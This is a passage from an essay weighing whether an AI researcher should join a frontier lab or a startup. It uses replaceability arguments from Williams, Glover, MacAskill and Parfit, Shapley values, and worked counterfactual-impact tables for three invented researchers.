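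Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, is the largest example. People who disagree about whether the company does good will also disagree about whether the career capital its founders gained at OpenAI did good.

This list is also a biased sample, because magazines don't cover researchers who leave a lab and achieve little. Judging by the figures on departures from DeepMind, most people who leave a lab probably take another job in AI.

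Career capital is also partly replaceable. If she turns down the lab, the displaced candidate gets the same training and the same famous name on his CV. Her later work belongs in o only to the extent that she would use the training and the name better than he would. That difference could be large for someone who plans to become a government adviser or start an auditing organisation, but it is about zero for someone who expects to move to a rival lab for more money.

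A startup gives a different kind of career capital. An early employee may hire people, talk to customers and run a whole project within a year, which is useful preparation for starting an organisation. If the company fails, though, few people will have heard of it. A researcher who joins a startup may still be able to join a lab later. Axios reports that Weng left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, and that within days there was news of her return to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. But as a co-founder of a famous company, she had more to offer OpenAI than most startup employees would.

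Later work is also worth less if there is little time left to do it. If Jack Clark is right that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, a researcher who joins a lab now and spends two years gaining experience could use up most of the time in which that experience matters. An AI disaster could also make the lab's name an embarrassment, and having worked there might count against her when she applies for some government jobs, though many former lab employees have got such jobs.

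### Handcuffs, silence and drift

All this assumes that she will still be willing and able to give, object or leave when the time comes. Several things about a lab job make that less likely.

"Golden handcuffs" are pay arrangements that make leaving expensive. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million of shares, a quarter of which become hers each year. If she leaves after one year, she loses $3 million. If she had pledged 30% of the shares to charity, $900,000 of that loss would fall on the charity, which gives her another reason to stay. A startup may offer the same kind of schedule, but its shares are easier to give up because they will probably be worth nothing.

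Owning shares can also affect what people say after they leave. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company required him to promise not to criticise it in order to keep shares he had already earned. He refused to sign but kept the shares anyway. Other former employees may have signed, and we would expect to hear less from them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* dates this practice to before May 2024, but warns that confidentiality agreements and unsold shares can still constrain people. Anthropic's stock-market listing should make it easier for employees to sell their shares and so remove that conflict of interest.

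Some researchers speak very freely while employed. Curi reports that the most sought-after ones can criticise rivals and comment on the AI race on social media. A less famous employee may face stricter rules, or may avoid supporting a protest group that her manager dislikes. Working at a startup that depends on a lab's models or money could make her just as cautious.

Her opinions may change too. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* predicts that people's views will move towards those of the people they read and talk to every day, often without their noticing, and points out that employees' wealth depends on the lab's success. If she had a 10% chance each year of losing interest in the things that set her apart from the displaced candidate, she would have a 59% chance of still caring about them after five years, and would have to discount any plans for year five by about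 40%.

Nobody seems to have measured this drift, and it can go in the other direction. Coxon said his work at first felt much like any other mathematical research, but he became frightened as he saw what the next models might be able to do. He also said that staying at a lab is a way of coping with powerlessness, because you can at least watch the next model being trained. Some people whose views change at a lab may be learning from evidence that outsiders don't see. A ten-person startup could change a researcher's mind faster than a lab could, because she might spend most of her waking hours with the same few people, who all need to believe the company will succeed.

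Kokotajlo uses the term "moral debt" for a company's plan to gain power by building dangerous technology now and to use that power for good later. Competitors always give the company a reason to postpone doing good. A researcher takes on the same kind of debt when she accepts a job she considers harmful so that she can later donate money or use her influence or experience for good. She can limit the debt by giving the money away each year and by telling a friend outside the company in advance what would make her resign.

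## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do the job

People who accept a job they consider harmful often say that somebody else would have done it anyway. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, examined this excuse through the case of George, an imaginary chemist with a new PhD, poor health and small children, who can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will then go to a candidate without George's scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

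Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, would tell George to take the post. Suppose his research would do 5 units of harm and his rival's would do 8, and the laboratory would certainly hire the rival if George declined. By accepting, George prevents 3 units of harm and also supports his family. According to Williams, a utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts everyone's happiness) would find it obvious that George should accept.

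But the calculation leaves out what the rival does next. The older chemist's argument works only if the rival ends up somewhere fairly harmless, and we don't know from the story whether he would.

### Williams's objection from integrity

Williams accepted the calculation of results but denied that it settles what George should do. If only results count, George is as responsible for the harm he fails to prevent as for the harm he does himself, which Williams called negative responsibility. George's duty would then depend on a stranger's character, because, leaving his family aside, he should become a weapons scientist if his rival is zealous but not if his rival is lazy.

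Williams thought that people build their lives around some of their commitments, such as a cause or a career. He considered it absurd to expect someone to drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans change which action would do the most good. Someone who did so would no longer be acting on his own convictions, and so would quite literally lose his integrity.

A consequentialist might answer by counting George's misery against taking the job. Williams thought this wouldn't help, because if taking the job is best, George's guilt is irrational by the consequentialist's own standards and shouldn't count for much. George also sees his reluctance as more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong.

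Williams did think other people's plans can matter. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. He didn't fully explain why the cases differ, but suggested it might matter that the villagers are standing in front of Jim, whereas other potential victims are hypothetical, far away or in the future. By that test, someone who joins an AI lab to keep out a more reckless candidate is more like George than Jim, since the catastrophe she hopes to make less likely may never happen.

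### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the excuse has five premises:

1. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it.
2. He will do at least as much harm in it as she would.
3. If she takes it, he won't do harm somewhere else instead.
4. She isn't giving up the chance to do good somewhere else.
5. An act that leaves the world no worse is not wrong.

If all five are true, taking the job is not wrong. People who use the excuse usually mention only the claim that someone else will take the job.

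Some of these premises are likely to fail at a frontier lab, which may be short of good researchers and whose other candidates may do similar work elsewhere. (Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the chain of replacements that follows a career choice the "Iteration Effect".)

The excuse that someone else would do the job can fail even for someone who thinks that only results matter. Glover (1975) defended roughly this position in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people believe far too easily that their own acts make no difference.

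Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes his best-known example. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so together they take everybody's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm, equal to stealing one whole lunch, even though no villager would notice the loss of a single bean.

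By the same reasoning, a researcher who brings a catastrophe slightly closer can't treat her contribution as zero just because it is too small to notice. But the example assumes that a bean left by one bandit stays on the plate. If another bandit would take it, leaving it feeds nobody, and Glover would have to say that taking it makes no difference.

Glover did think that refusing can have further effects. In a line that Stafforini quotes, he writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If George turns down the weapons post, other chemists may find it easier to do the same. Williams doubted this in George's case, because nobody was watching George, and his colleagues had probably already made up their minds. A well-known researcher who publicly turns down a lab is more likely to influence others.

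### When everybody uses the same excuse

The belief that someone else will do it can help to make itself true. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the gassing of healthy mice. Some decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0% of them took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where a single person's agreement would kill eight mice. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every group lost all its mice. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

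People were more likely to take the money if they thought someone else in their group would. From these beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have agreed to kill eight mice if they had been deciding alone. At that rate, about 47% of the groups would have spared their mice. The 8.9% comes from a statistical model and may be far off, but it suggests that many mice died because people expected others in their group to agree.

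Glover similarly worried that if most people believed it was acceptable to take part in harm when their own part seemed harmless, they would use the idea to excuse terrible behaviour. He considered whether the few people who could apply it properly should therefore keep it to themselves. Williams disliked moral practices that work only while most people misunderstand them. In 2015, after describing how readers had misused the idea of replaceability, 80,000 Hours said publicly that it might have been better "not to draw attention to it".

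### Harmful jobs that pay for good causes

George's older colleague went further than the usual excuse and claimed that taking the job would do some good. MacAskill (2013), a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, made a general argument of this kind in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that altruistic people can often do more good in a well-paid but "morally controversial" job, such as one in petrochemicals or finance, than in a harmless job with lower pay, provided they give away much of what they earn.

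MacAskill's main example is Sophie, who could become a petrochemical engineer and donate some of her earnings. Her company's emissions would slightly harm everyone in the world. If another engineer would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill says the people climate change will hurt most would all want her to take it.

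Financial trading is harder to defend, because Sophie would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. MacAskill thinks she could still be right to take the job if the harm is only a side effect. But unless she does less harm than her replacement would, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like carbon emissions, since a disaster that killed everybody would have the same victims whoever built the system.

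MacAskill's argument is weakest where it compares Sophie with her replacement. In the charity case, he supposes that she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, because a charity that selects well hires the better worker. But in the oil case, he sees no reason to think she would cause more emissions than another engineer. An oil company that selects equally well would presumably also produce more with her than with her replacement.

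She could try to do less damage. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately kept his factories for the Nazis inefficient and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was in charge, while an ordinary engineer or AI researcher who held back would have to deceive her manager and would probably lose the job if the manager noticed.

#### MacAskill's answer to Williams

MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams was right about George, but thinks few people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the industries that pay best, and other people's commitments rest on a mistake. Suppose a campaigner hates oil companies because she cares about the climate. If she could do more for the climate by working at one and donating her pay, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to change her mind about the job. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels,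 who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research.

This answer is hard to apply to the campaigner without also applying it to George. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and taking the post would slow the research. So either he is mistaken too, or he is committed to having no part in making such weapons, whatever anyone else does. The campaigner could have the same kind of commitment about oil.

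#### Where to draw the line

*If you want to do the most good*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post replying to MacAskill, objects that replaceability could justify anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as someone equally capable is willing to do it. MacAskill had excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to do such work and partly because it would give philanthropy a bad name. The post answers that people who think of themselves as good have committed terrible crimes, that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools, and that bankers are unpopular too.

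But the post sets aside MacAskill's other, better reasons. A contract killer intends to harm his victim, while an engineer doesn't intend to harm anybody. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested, along similar lines, that what a replacement would do can't excuse gross violations of people's rights but can matter when a job contributes to harm indirectly. The post's author replied with the example of ten killers who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, so that each contribution is indirect but not innocent.

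It isn't clear which side of Chappell's line capabilities research falls on. Someone who thinks it exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent might say it violates those people's rights, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that most people would accept it for the benefits, would not.

### Shooting someone just before a hitman does

80,000 Hours used a comparison with murder to show that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim first. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, made the same comparison about his job as its chief financial officer. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

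80,000 Hours adds that doing harm can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. A consequentialist can accept these points. But most people would still condemn the shooting if nobody found out about it and the killer died the next day. Their judgment is good evidence against the premise that an act is wrong only if it makes the world worse. It is much weaker evidence about jobs in general, because the shooting is a deliberate killing that benefits nobody.

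*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows how much the benefit of an act can matter. In one case, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y does something that saves another person's life but also kills the poisoned man painlessly. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly, because the man was about to die anyway and someone else survives. If Y kills the man without saving anyone, Parfit thinks Y acts wrongly. Neither X nor Y made the outcome worse on his own, given what the other did, but they harmed the man together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently.

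This lets people who care about consequences condemn an act that makes no difference by itself. It applies better to a group of researchers who are all doing harmful work than to a single vacancy, where the next candidate hasn't yet done anything.

### How to count when several people contribute

Parfit argued that dividing the credit for a joint result equally among the people who produced it leads to bad decisions.

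Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners. Four people on a platform can raise them to the surface, and five have volunteered. One of the five could instead save ten other people by herself. If she credits herself with an equal share of the joint rescue, she counts twenty lives saved by staying and ten by leaving, so she stays. But the other four would have rescued the miners without her, so her staying saves no additional lives, and the ten other people die.

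Now suppose only four people are available and the rescue needs all of them. One could go elsewhere and save fifty people. If she counts only her share of the joint rescue, which is twenty-five, she leaves and a hundred miners die. In both cases she should ignore the shares and compare what would happen if she stayed with what would happen if she left. The difference is her counterfactual impact.

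#### The Shapley value

People's individual counterfactual impacts don't always add up to their combined impact. Suppose either of two researchers could complete a project alone. If one leaves, the other finishes it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. But if both left, the project wouldn't get done.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, divides the total differently. Imagine the members of a group arriving one at a time, and give each person whatever value she adds on arrival. Then average her contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. With n people there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so a person's Shapley value is

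(1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [V(those before her, plus her) − V(those before her)]

where V is what a group can achieve. Two researchers can arrive in only two orders.

| Who arrives first | Researcher A adds | Researcher B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people should use the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. He points out that Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero on the invention of calculus, since the other would still have invented it, while the Shapley value gives them half each. The Shapley value also divides up blame. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy does all the damage, none of them makes a difference, because another copy would have done the same damage. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth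 of it.

Sempere also thinks that people who maximise their own counterfactual impact can make the world worse. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project needs $2,000 and is worth 15, while two others need $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. If Alice and Bob both fund the larger project, it fails if either withdraws, so each can claim an impact of 15. If they fund one small project each, each can claim only 10, but the total value is 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to the better plan.

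Counterfactual reasoning goes wrong here only if Alice and Bob choose separately. Parfit advises each of them to ask whether they could do better as a group and, if so, to persuade the other. If Bob has already paid for the large project and can't get his money back, Alice should help finish it, because a total of 15 is better than 10.

#### Credit for people who were never hired

Sempere applies the Shapley value to hiring too. Suppose that a post is worth 100, and that several equally good applicants would otherwise do nothing of value. The employer adds 100 on arrival unless it comes before all the applicants. With n applicants this happens in one order out of n + 1, so the employer's Shapley value is 100 × n/(n + 1). With seven applicants, that is 87.5, which leaves about 1.8 for each of them. (Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, but these are the figures for six applicants.)

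People seem to assign credit in a similar way. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked participants about imaginary villagers who had built a ship together. The participants held a carpenter less responsible for the ship when more carpenters could have taken his place.

But the Shapley value treats all seven applicants alike, so the six the employer rejected get as much credit as the one who did the work. If the job were in a weapons laboratory, they would also get as much blame. George would share responsibility for the weapons if he had merely been willing to make them. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, like Williams, that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves.

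#### Dividing credit and making a decision

The usual reply to Sempere is that Shapley values may be a fair way to divide credit, but a person needn't use them to decide what to do. Suppose both researchers are working on the project, which either could finish alone, and A could leave to do other work worth 30. Her Shapley value is 50 if she stays, so she might turn the other work down. But B would finish the project without her, so the total would rise from 100 to 130 if she left.

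If the project needed both of them, her Shapley value would still be 50, but the total would fall from 100 to 30 if she left. Her Shapley value is therefore the same in both cases, even though the right decision in one is the opposite of the right decision in the other.

Defenders can answer that she should calculate the Shapley value of each choice, taking account of what each researcher would do alone. If she leaves, the pair achieve 130. She adds 100 when she is counted first and 30 when she is counted second, so her average is 65. This is more than the 50 she is credited with if she stays, so she should go. The method works because her choice changes only what the pair achieve together, and she is credited with half of any increase, but she could then have reached the same answer by simply comparing the two totals, 100 and 130.

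Shapley values are more useful for sharing a prize or deciding whom to fund next, where double-counting would be a problem. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends using them in groups that cooperate, because donors who each claim the full benefit of a joint project may fund the wrong things.

A researcher whose refusal would make no difference by itself can also follow Parfit's advice and find out what the other candidates think. Suppose she and six other finalists all agree to refuse a harmful post. If each of the others has an 80% chance of keeping to the agreement, independently of the rest, her refusal has a 26% chance of leaving the post empty. With two others instead of six, the chance would be 64%. Both figures would be lower if the employer could advertise again and find someone outside the agreement.

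## A worked comparison of a lab offer and a startup offer

This section puts numbers into the formula for three invented researchers. Joan does capabilities research and barely cleared a frontier lab's hiring bar. Victor is a safety researcher whose specialism is so rare that the lab offering him a job might not find anyone else. Ruth is a generalist who can write code, run experiments and talk to customers, and she has an offer from a ten-person startup in its first year.

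The formula is D = m·v·(q − p·q') + p·r + o, where p is the chance that the employer fills the post anyway, r is the value of what the next candidate does instead, and o is the value of what only this researcher would do.

We set the value of two years of Joan's work at the lab at 100 points. Each table has low, middle and high columns, with inputs that make the researcher's counterfactual impact small, moderate or large. All the inputs are assumptions, some based on estimates from earlier sections and others on guesses. For now, we assume that everybody's work does good.

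### Joan, near the lab's hiring bar

The weakest of the lab's ten recruits was only about 1% better than the next candidate, so the next candidate gets 99 points in the low and middle columns. The high column uses a 6% gap, in case Joan was further above the hiring bar than she thinks.

The lab is growing fast and might have hired both the researcher and the next candidate, so p is 0.8 in the middle column. The middle value of r is 50, as it would be if the next candidate had an even chance of doing similar work at another lab that would otherwise have found nobody.

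| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Joan's work (m·v·q) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the next candidate's work in the post (m·v·q') | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Chance that the lab fills the post anyway (p) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of what the next candidate does instead (r) | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| What only Joan would do (o) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Work added in the post: m·v·q − p·m·v·q' | 1 | 20.8 | 53 |
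| Work added elsewhere: p·r | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Counterfactual impact (D) | 1 | 60.8 | 98 |

Joan's impact could range from almost nothing to almost all the value of her work, and her skill explains very little of this range. In the middle column, she is only 1 point better than the next candidate but still has an impact of 61, because the lab might have hired both of them and the next candidate does useful work elsewhere. Someone who considered only how replaceable she is in the job would get the result in the low column.

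### Victor, whose post might stay empty

80,000 Hours thinks that safety posts at labs can be very hard to fill because they need a lot of skill, sometimes years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also says that there are still too few people for many of the problems labs work on. Employers told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes leave a post unfilled when their top candidate turns it down. The middle column therefore uses p = 0.5.

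If only three people could plausibly do the job, the expected gap between the top two would be 0.85 standard deviations in hiring score, which translates to 0.36 standard deviations in performance. The next candidate would then do 12% or 18% less than Victor, depending on which of the two estimates of how widely lab researchers differ is used. The middle column uses 15%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
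|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Victor's work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the next candidate's work in the post | 88 | 85 | 82 |
| Chance that the lab fills the post anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of what the next candidate does instead | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| What only Victor would do | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Work added in the post | 20.8 | 57.5 | 83.6 |
| Work added elsewhere | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| Counterfactual impact | 38.8 | 77.5 | 107.6 |

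Victor's range is much narrower than Joan's. Even if the lab were certain to fill the post, his middle estimate would fall only to 55. The high figure is above 100 because it includes 10 points for things that only he would do, such as objecting to an unsafe release.

Victor's 100 points may not be worth the same as Joan's. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, one more adds 0.33% to their number, while one more employee adds 0.02% to a company of 5,000. Victor's work could be worth several times as much as Joan's if safety research reduces the risk, or very little if the labs ignore it.

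### How much the startup has to matter

Ruth's startup needs a place on the same scale before her offer can go into a table. Suppose she would account for 6% of what the startup achieves, which is the average loss when a startup's early joiner died, and that a typical hire moves a lab's results by 0.02%. If S is the value of everything the startup achieves and L is the same for the lab, her direct impact is larger at the startup when

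6% × S > 0.02% × L

which means that S has to be more than 1/300 of L.

The 0.02% is one person in 5,000, which is close to Anthropic's headcount, and it matches what the production function gives for a lab with 1,500 researchers. It could easily be too high or too low. One person in the 8,000 that OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026 is 0.0125%, which would lower the break-even point to 1/480. But under the plans Tetley relayed, many of the new hires would work in product development and sales, so this may understate a researcher's share. Epoch AI also mentions a model of AI research in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds exponentially less, because people keep finding the same ideas. On the other hand, someone who leads a group with 5% of a lab's compute and improves its results by 10% moves the lab by 0.5%, so the startup would have to matter a twelfth as much as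 the lab to break even.

S is an average that includes the cases in which the startup fails. If the startup has a 30% chance of success and achieves nothing otherwise, it has to matter 1/90 as much as the lab when it succeeds. With a 10% chance, it has to matter 1/30 as much, and with a 1% chance, 1/3 as much. If the chance is below 1 in 300, even a startup that became as important as the lab wouldn't be enough.

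The 30% is already fairly optimistic. Of the American workplaces in the information sector that opened in March 2013, 44.3% were still operating after five years and 29.1% after ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That sector includes publishers and film studios as well as software firms, and a business can survive for ten years without mattering much. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) covers 12,249 seed rounds, usually a company's first substantial investment, and tracks which companies went on to raise a Series A, the next large one. Of the startups that raised seed money in late 2019, 32.6% had reached a Series A within two years, but no group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. Some startups that didn't raise a Series A may not have needed the money, though Walker doubts that this explains much of the fall.

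#### A smaller effect at the startup

The 6% figure measures the effect of losing someone who had already joined. If the startup would hire its second choice if Ruth declined, her decision changes its results by only about 0.4%. But the lab may have a second choice too, and the break-even point depends on which employer could replace her.

| Situation | Change at the startup | Change at the lab | The startup must matter at least |
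|---|---|---|---|
| Neither employer can replace her | 6% | 0.02% | 1/300 |
| The same, with the smaller loss found at startups that survived | 3.5% | 0.02% | 1/175 |
| Both hire their next candidate, and she was the lab's fifth-best recruit of ten | 0.4% | 0.0016% | 1/250 |
| Both hire their next candidate, and she was the lab's tenth-best recruit of ten | 0.4% | 0.0002% | 1/2,000 |
| The startup hires its next candidate, and the lab would have hired both people | 0.4% | 0.02% | 1/20 |
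| The startup finds nobody, and the lab replaces its fifth-best recruit | 6% | 0.0016% | 1/3,750 |

When both employers replace her and she was the lab's fifth-best recruit, the break-even point stays close to 1/300, because the discount is about the same on both sides. If she was the lab's tenth-best recruit, the lab loses almost nothing by replacing her, and the break-even point falls to 1/2,000. It also moves a long way when only one employer can replace her. (The table leaves out what the next candidates do elsewhere.)

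The 1/300 threshold is very high when measured in money, since 1/300 of Anthropic's $1.27 trillion value is $4.2 billion. A startup that investors value at $20 million is worth about 1/63,500 as much as Anthropic, and that valuation already allows for the chance that it fails. The startup would have to do over 200 times as much good per dollar of its value as Anthropic does for Ruth's direct impact to be larger there. That is hard to believe if both companies sell similar coding assistants. It is easier to believe if the startup is a safety company whose methods every lab might adopt, or if the lab's good and bad effects nearly cancel.

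### Ruth, the startup's early joiner

Suppose Ruth's startup would matter 1/100 as much as the lab if it succeeded. Joan's 100 points are 0.02% of what the lab achieves, so the lab's total is 500,000 points and the successful startup's is 5,000. Ruth's 6% of that is 300 points, and the table shows this figure multiplied by the chance of success.

Being a generalist may not count against her. Choi and colleagues found no evidence that startups suffered more when the early joiner who died had experience in a closely related industry. They also found that losing an early joiner cut employment by about 7% at corporations, which venture-backed startups normally are, but had no such effect at businesses with a single owner. But a generalist is probably easier for a startup to replace than Victor, so the middle value of p is 0.8.

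The low column covers the case where she leaves after 18 months, whereas the second choice would have stayed. The startup then loses knowledge worth 6 points, which appears as a negative o.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Ruth's work if the startup succeeds | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that it succeeds | 10% | 30% | 44% |
| Value of Ruth's work on average (m·v·q) | 30 | 90 | 132 |
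| Value of the next candidate's work in the post | 28.5 | 84.6 | 121.4 |
| Chance that the startup fills the post anyway | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of what the next candidate does instead | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| What only Ruth would do | −6 | 0 | 15 |
| Work added in the post | 2.9 | 22.3 | 71.3 |
| Work added elsewhere | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Counterfactual impact | −3.1 | 46.3 | 116.3 |

In the low column, Ruth makes the world slightly worse by joining the startup, even though the job is useful and she does it well. She is 5% better than the next candidate, but the startup would almost certainly have hired him, and her early departure harms it more than her extra skill helped it.

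### Changing one input at a time

If Ruth also has Joan's offer from the lab, with Joan's middle inputs, the lab offer comes to 60.8 points and the startup offer to 46.3. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| What changes | Lab | Startup | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8 | 46.3 | Lab |
| The lab's next candidate is 6% worse than Ruth, not 1% | 64.8 | 46.3 | Lab |
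| The lab is certain to fill the post | 51.0 | 46.3 | Lab |
| The lab's next candidate does nothing useful elsewhere | 20.8 | 46.3 | Startup |
| The startup's next candidate is 8% worse than Ruth, not 6% | 60.8 | 47.8 | Lab |
| The startup has a 44% chance of success, not 30% | 60.8 | 56.7 | Lab |
| Ruth accounts for 3% of the startup's results, not 6% | 60.8 | 35.2 | Lab |
| The startup has only a 50% chance of filling the post | 60.8 | 62.7 | Startup |
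| The startup's next candidate does work worth 60 elsewhere, not 30 | 60.8 | 70.3 | Startup |
| Only Ruth would persuade the founders to drop a bad product, worth 15 | 60.8 | 61.3 | Startup |
| A successful startup matters 1/50 as much as the lab, not 1/100 | 60.8 | 68.6 | Startup |
| The lab's work does harm | −60.8 | 46.3 | Startup |
| The startup's work does harm | 60.8 | 1.7 | Lab |

The skill gap barely matters at either employer, though people probably argue about it most. Reversing the sign of v at the lab changes the lab's total by about 122 points, far more than changing anything else in the table. No change that leaves the signs alone moves either total by more than 40 points.

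The row for a harmful lab is based on the assumption that the next candidate would also do harmful work at another lab. If he would instead do safety research worth 50, Ruth's impact at the lab is +19.2, even though her own work does 100 points of harm, because her taking the job leads him to do useful work instead of harmful work. Her impact at a harmful startup is just above zero for the same reason. In both cases, though, the other offer is still better.

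Ruth won't know the sign of v for certain, so she could put a probability on it. Suppose the lab's work does either the good in the middle column or an equal amount of harm. If she is 70% sure that it does good, her expected impact at the lab is 0.7 × 60.8 − 0.3 × 60.8, or 24.3 points. She would have to be more than 88% sure for the lab to beat the startup's 46.3. Hardly anyone who has thought about the arguments over AI progress could honestly be that confident about capabilities research. The startup's figure would need a similar discount if it trained its own models, but probably a smaller one if it helped hospitals use existing models.

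The answer reverses easily partly because the offers start only 14.5 points apart. If a successful startup would matter a tenth as much as the lab, Ruth's impact at the startup would be about 247. Of the changes in the table, only harm from the startup's work would then put the lab back ahead. With everything else at its middle value, the two offers are equal when a successful startup matters about 1/61 as much as the lab, or about 1/200 after allowing for the 70% chance of failure. The simple calculation gave 1/300, so including p, q' and r didn't change the order of magnitude.

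### Questions that would narrow the estimate

Employers and their staff could answer several questions that bear directly on the inputs. The effects below are on Ruth's two offers.

- What would you do if I said no? If the startup would manage without anyone, p is 0 and her impact there rises from 46 to 90. If the lab would have hired the next candidate as well, her impact there rises from 61 to 100. Recruiters like to tell people that they are irreplaceable, so it may be better to ask what happened the last time somebody turned down a similar offer.
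- How long has the post been open? Suppose suitable candidates turn up at random, on average once every six months. Over a two-year job, p is then about 0.75, and Ruth's impact at the startup is 49. If they turn up once a year, p is about 0.57 and her impact is 59. But a post that has been open for a year may also mean that the employer isn't in a hurry to fill it, and the length of the search hardly matters if a good runner-up is waiting for a call.
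- How many candidates were near the bar, and did you hire them all? If the lab turned away five people it would have been happy to employ, p is close to 1. If it hired everybody it liked, p is close to 0.
- Who controls the research compute? In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said that the time it takes to run experiments would be the main limit on faster progress, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run. A new researcher with no compute of her own may mostly make the queue longer. If this cut the value of a researcher's work to 30 points at every lab, Ruth's impact at the lab would fall from 61 to 18.
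- What would the next candidate do? An employer shouldn't tell her who he is, but it may know whether most of its finalists have offers from other labs. If he would do nothing useful elsewhere, her impact at the lab falls to 21. If he would do work worth 80, it rises to 85.

Ruth should also find out how old the company is. If she would join after its first year, the lasting 6% is probably too high, because Choi and colleagues found that losing people hired in the second year did only temporary damage.

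No employer can tell her what v is, but former employees can help a little by telling her what the company did with work like hers.

### Is the estimate too uncertain to use?

Joan's impact ranges from 1 to 98 points and Ruth's from −3 to 116, which is so wide that the arithmetic may not have been worth doing. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is "usually too hard to model", and in its 2015 article it preferred to rely on the importance of the work, personal fit and career capital. It added that somebody who fits a post well is probably not very replaceable anyway. A commenter on the blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* makes a similar case, estimating that replaceability multiplies a person's impact by roughly 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the job market. That is a real reduction, but the commenter thinks people should focus on choosing a cause, finding work they can be good at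 and building career capital.

The middle estimates are consistent with this comment. Joan keeps 61% of her direct impact, Victor 78% and Ruth 51%. If the factor lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for both of a researcher's offers, replaceability can change their order only when one has less than four times the direct impact of the other. A researcher who thinks her work would be ten times as valuable at a safety startup as at a lab, or the reverse, can then rank the offers without estimating replaceability.

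Most of what the critics recommend is already in the formula. Fit is q, the importance of the organisation's work is v together with part of m, and career capital is part of o. The critics leave out q', which made almost no difference, and p and r, which can be ignored if they are about the same at both employers. Ruth's direct impact is 100 at the lab and 90 at the startup, so she would choose the lab based on direct impact alone, as she would using the full formula with the middle inputs.

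The two methods give different answers when one employer would find somebody else and the other wouldn't. If the startup had only an even chance of filling its post, direct impact would still favour the lab, but the full formula would narrowly favour the startup. In the earlier example where the better lab researcher should join the startup, choosing by fit would send her to the lab, because she fits the lab better even though her lead over the other candidate is much bigger at the startup.

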